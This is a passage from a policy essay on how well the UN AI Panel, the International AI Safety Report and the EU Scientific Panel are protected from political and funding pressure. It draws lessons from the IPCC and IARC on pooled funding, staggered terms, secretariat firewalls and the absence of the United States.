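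The IPCC then created an executive committee, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, and revised its guidance on uncertainty. These reforms dealt mainly with mistakes and weak management, and governments kept their power to approve the summary line by line.

A government's approval also does not guarantee its successors' support. American delegates helped approve the IPCC's summaries for decades, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the panel. An AI body that accepted weaker wording to keep a government's support could still lose that support later.

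### How exposed is the UN AI Panel?

The United States let the resolution that founded the UN AI Panel pass by consensus in August 2025 but opposed the appointment of its members six months later. The General Assembly approved the 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States. American diplomats objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate and should not dictate how countries govern AI. Their objection would be stronger against a regulator, because the Panel reviews evidence and can't tell any country what to do.

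The vote shows that one powerful state could not block the Panel. But the 117 governments that voted in favor were approving a list of names before the Panel had written anything, so we can't infer that they will defend it when it publishes something they dislike.

Because governments don't approve the Panel's findings, nobody can delete three-quarters of a section as delegates did in Berlin. But governments also have no stake in the wording, so a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that the government never agreed to it.

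This arrangement came out of the dispute between developing and richer countries that Oweke described. Neither side was simply for or against independence. If governments have no formal role, those with the most money and experts can still influence a panel informally. Smaller countries have fewer ways to do that, so they may see a seat on a supervisory committee as their only protection.

Funding is probably the Panel's weakest point. IARC can charge its members dues, but the Panel relies on voluntary support in addition to what the UN can spare. Its named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charitable fund created by eBay's founder and his wife. If the four gave equal amounts, losing one would remove a quarter of the donated money, whereas losing the United States would remove about 6.5% of IARC's dues. A private donor may also hold investments in the technology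 under review, so the UN should publish the size and conditions of every gift.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies leads the Panel's secretariat, although some states had wanted a different arrangement. The office already works on AI policy, so it knows the field and can start quickly. But it reports to the Secretary-General, who needs the cooperation of states that may object to the Panel's findings. The office also has an interest in a larger UN role in AI, which a grave assessment could help justify. Panel members are free to ignore the office's views, but they work part-time and depend on it for drafts, meetings and research.

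The Panel's 40 experts all began three-year terms in February 2026, so their terms end together in early 2029. A Secretary-General under pressure could then replace most of them without dismissing anyone, and the General Assembly could leave the Panel with no members by delaying the new appointments.

The other two AI bodies depend on fewer governments. The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in 2025 but not the second in 2026. The second edition appeared anyway because Britain supplied much of the staff. If Britain stopped supporting the report, it would need another host. The EU Scientific Panel has a firmer legal basis, but the European Commission appoints its experts, supports their work and decides what to do with their alerts. The Commission could weaken the panel by responding slowly, even if the experts remained free to write what they think.

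### Which protections would help?

*Pooled funding* reduces the power of any one donor. Governments and charities pay into a common fund without choosing which projects their money supports. Suppose a panel needs €5 million a year and accepts no more than 10% from one source. It would lose at most €500,000 a year if a donor left, and a reserve of that size would give it a year to find a replacement. If one donor paid half the budget, the panel would need a €2.5 million reserve for the same protection.

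A cap requires the panel to turn away money from generous donors until others join, and it fails if several governments withdraw together. IARC's experience also suggests that the panel should not budget for money that a donor has repeatedly failed to pay, and that it should use unconditional money to fund its most important work first. IARC left the Monographs partly dependent on grants, even though governments and companies attack them more often than its other work.

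*Fixed terms* protect experts from dismissal but not from a refusal to reappoint them. Watson lost his post in an election at the end of his term, so a rule against dismissal would not have saved him. An expert who hopes for a second term also has a reason to please whoever decides. A single term of five or six years would remove that motive, and appointing a third of the members every two years would stop one government or Secretary-General from replacing the whole panel. But a poor appointment would last longer, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The panel could invite temporary, non-voting experts to keep its knowledge current.

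*A firewall* separates the secretariat from the findings. Staff organise meetings and collect evidence, while the experts choose the questions, grade the evidence and approve the final text. Staff can still influence a finding by writing the first draft or deciding which papers the experts see, so the panel could publish its search methods, name the people who drafted each chapter and let the co-chairs choose the scientific staff. IARC's Working Groups already check the secretariat's literature searches. A stricter separation would give busy experts more work, so the panel would have to pay some of them or publish less.

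*Published procedures* help most against public attacks. Anyone can read IARC's classification of red meat and see that the American government described it incorrectly. Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to explain how it chooses its topics and handles conflicts of interest, which would let outsiders check similar accusations against the panel. But published procedures don't secure funding. NIH could reportedly end its work with IARC even though IARC's rules were far more detailed than those of any AI body.

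The procedures should also cover pressure from governments. If an official asks for a change to a draft or the removal of an expert, the panel could record the request and publish it with the finding. Officials could still point out mistakes, and many of their comments would be useful, but they could no longer make these requests in secret. The panel might have to protect the names of people who report pressure from their own governments.

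*Wide membership* makes it harder for one state to stop the work. When the United States refused to endorse IARC's strategy, the other members adopted it anyway. This protection depends on the voting rule, because if decisions require consensus, a wider membership gives more states the power to block them. Wide membership can also cause financial trouble. Iran's membership made IARC look more broadly supported, but Iran's unpaid bills left the agency with a budget shortfall.

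These measures work better together, because a panel whose experts have secure six-year terms can still run out of money in its second year, and one official may still be able to replace every member of a well-funded panel. For the UN AI Panel, staggered appointments and a broader group of donors are the most urgent measures, because the present arrangements could fail on a known date or through one donor's decision. Neither change would give governments more control over the findings.

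### Can the body do without the United States?

An assessment body can lose authority with some audiences and keep it with others, as IARC has. Germany's delegate told the Governing Council in May that German regulators use the Monographs as a scientific basis for their decisions. California's law still attaches consequences to IARC's findings, whatever the federal government thinks of them. An AI body could likewise remain useful to the many governments that buy and regulate AI systems but can't test them.

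Those governments also have some power over American developers. A company that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU must accept the Commission's powers under the AI Act. If several large markets relied on the same assessments, a developer would have a commercial reason to cooperate even if the US government took no interest. Testers can also examine downloadable models without permission from the developer or its government.

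The harder problem is access to the newest models. IARC can read a published American study whether or not NIH cooperates, and that study will still be useful in ten years. An AI body needs recent evidence about systems that may be available only on a company's own servers. The export order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models without a licence. A similar order would shut out most of an international body's testers, even if the developer wanted to let them in.

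Without American cooperation, the body could still assess released products, downloadable models and published research. It would know much less about models that developers use internally or are preparing to release, which may be the most capable ones. It should acknowledge this gap in each finding rather than fill it with confident guesses. Governments could then see which of their questions remain unanswered and press the United States or the developers for the missing evidence.

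American policy may also change again. The United States gave notice in 2020 that it would leave WHO, reversed the decision in January 2021 and left in 2026. An AI body should therefore make it easy for the country to return, but it should not soften its findings to win an endorsement that the next administration could withdraw. Meanwhile, it can keep appointing American scientists in a personal capacity, as the UN AI Panel has done. The US government can order its own employees not to take part. It has less control over professors, although many depend on federal grants.
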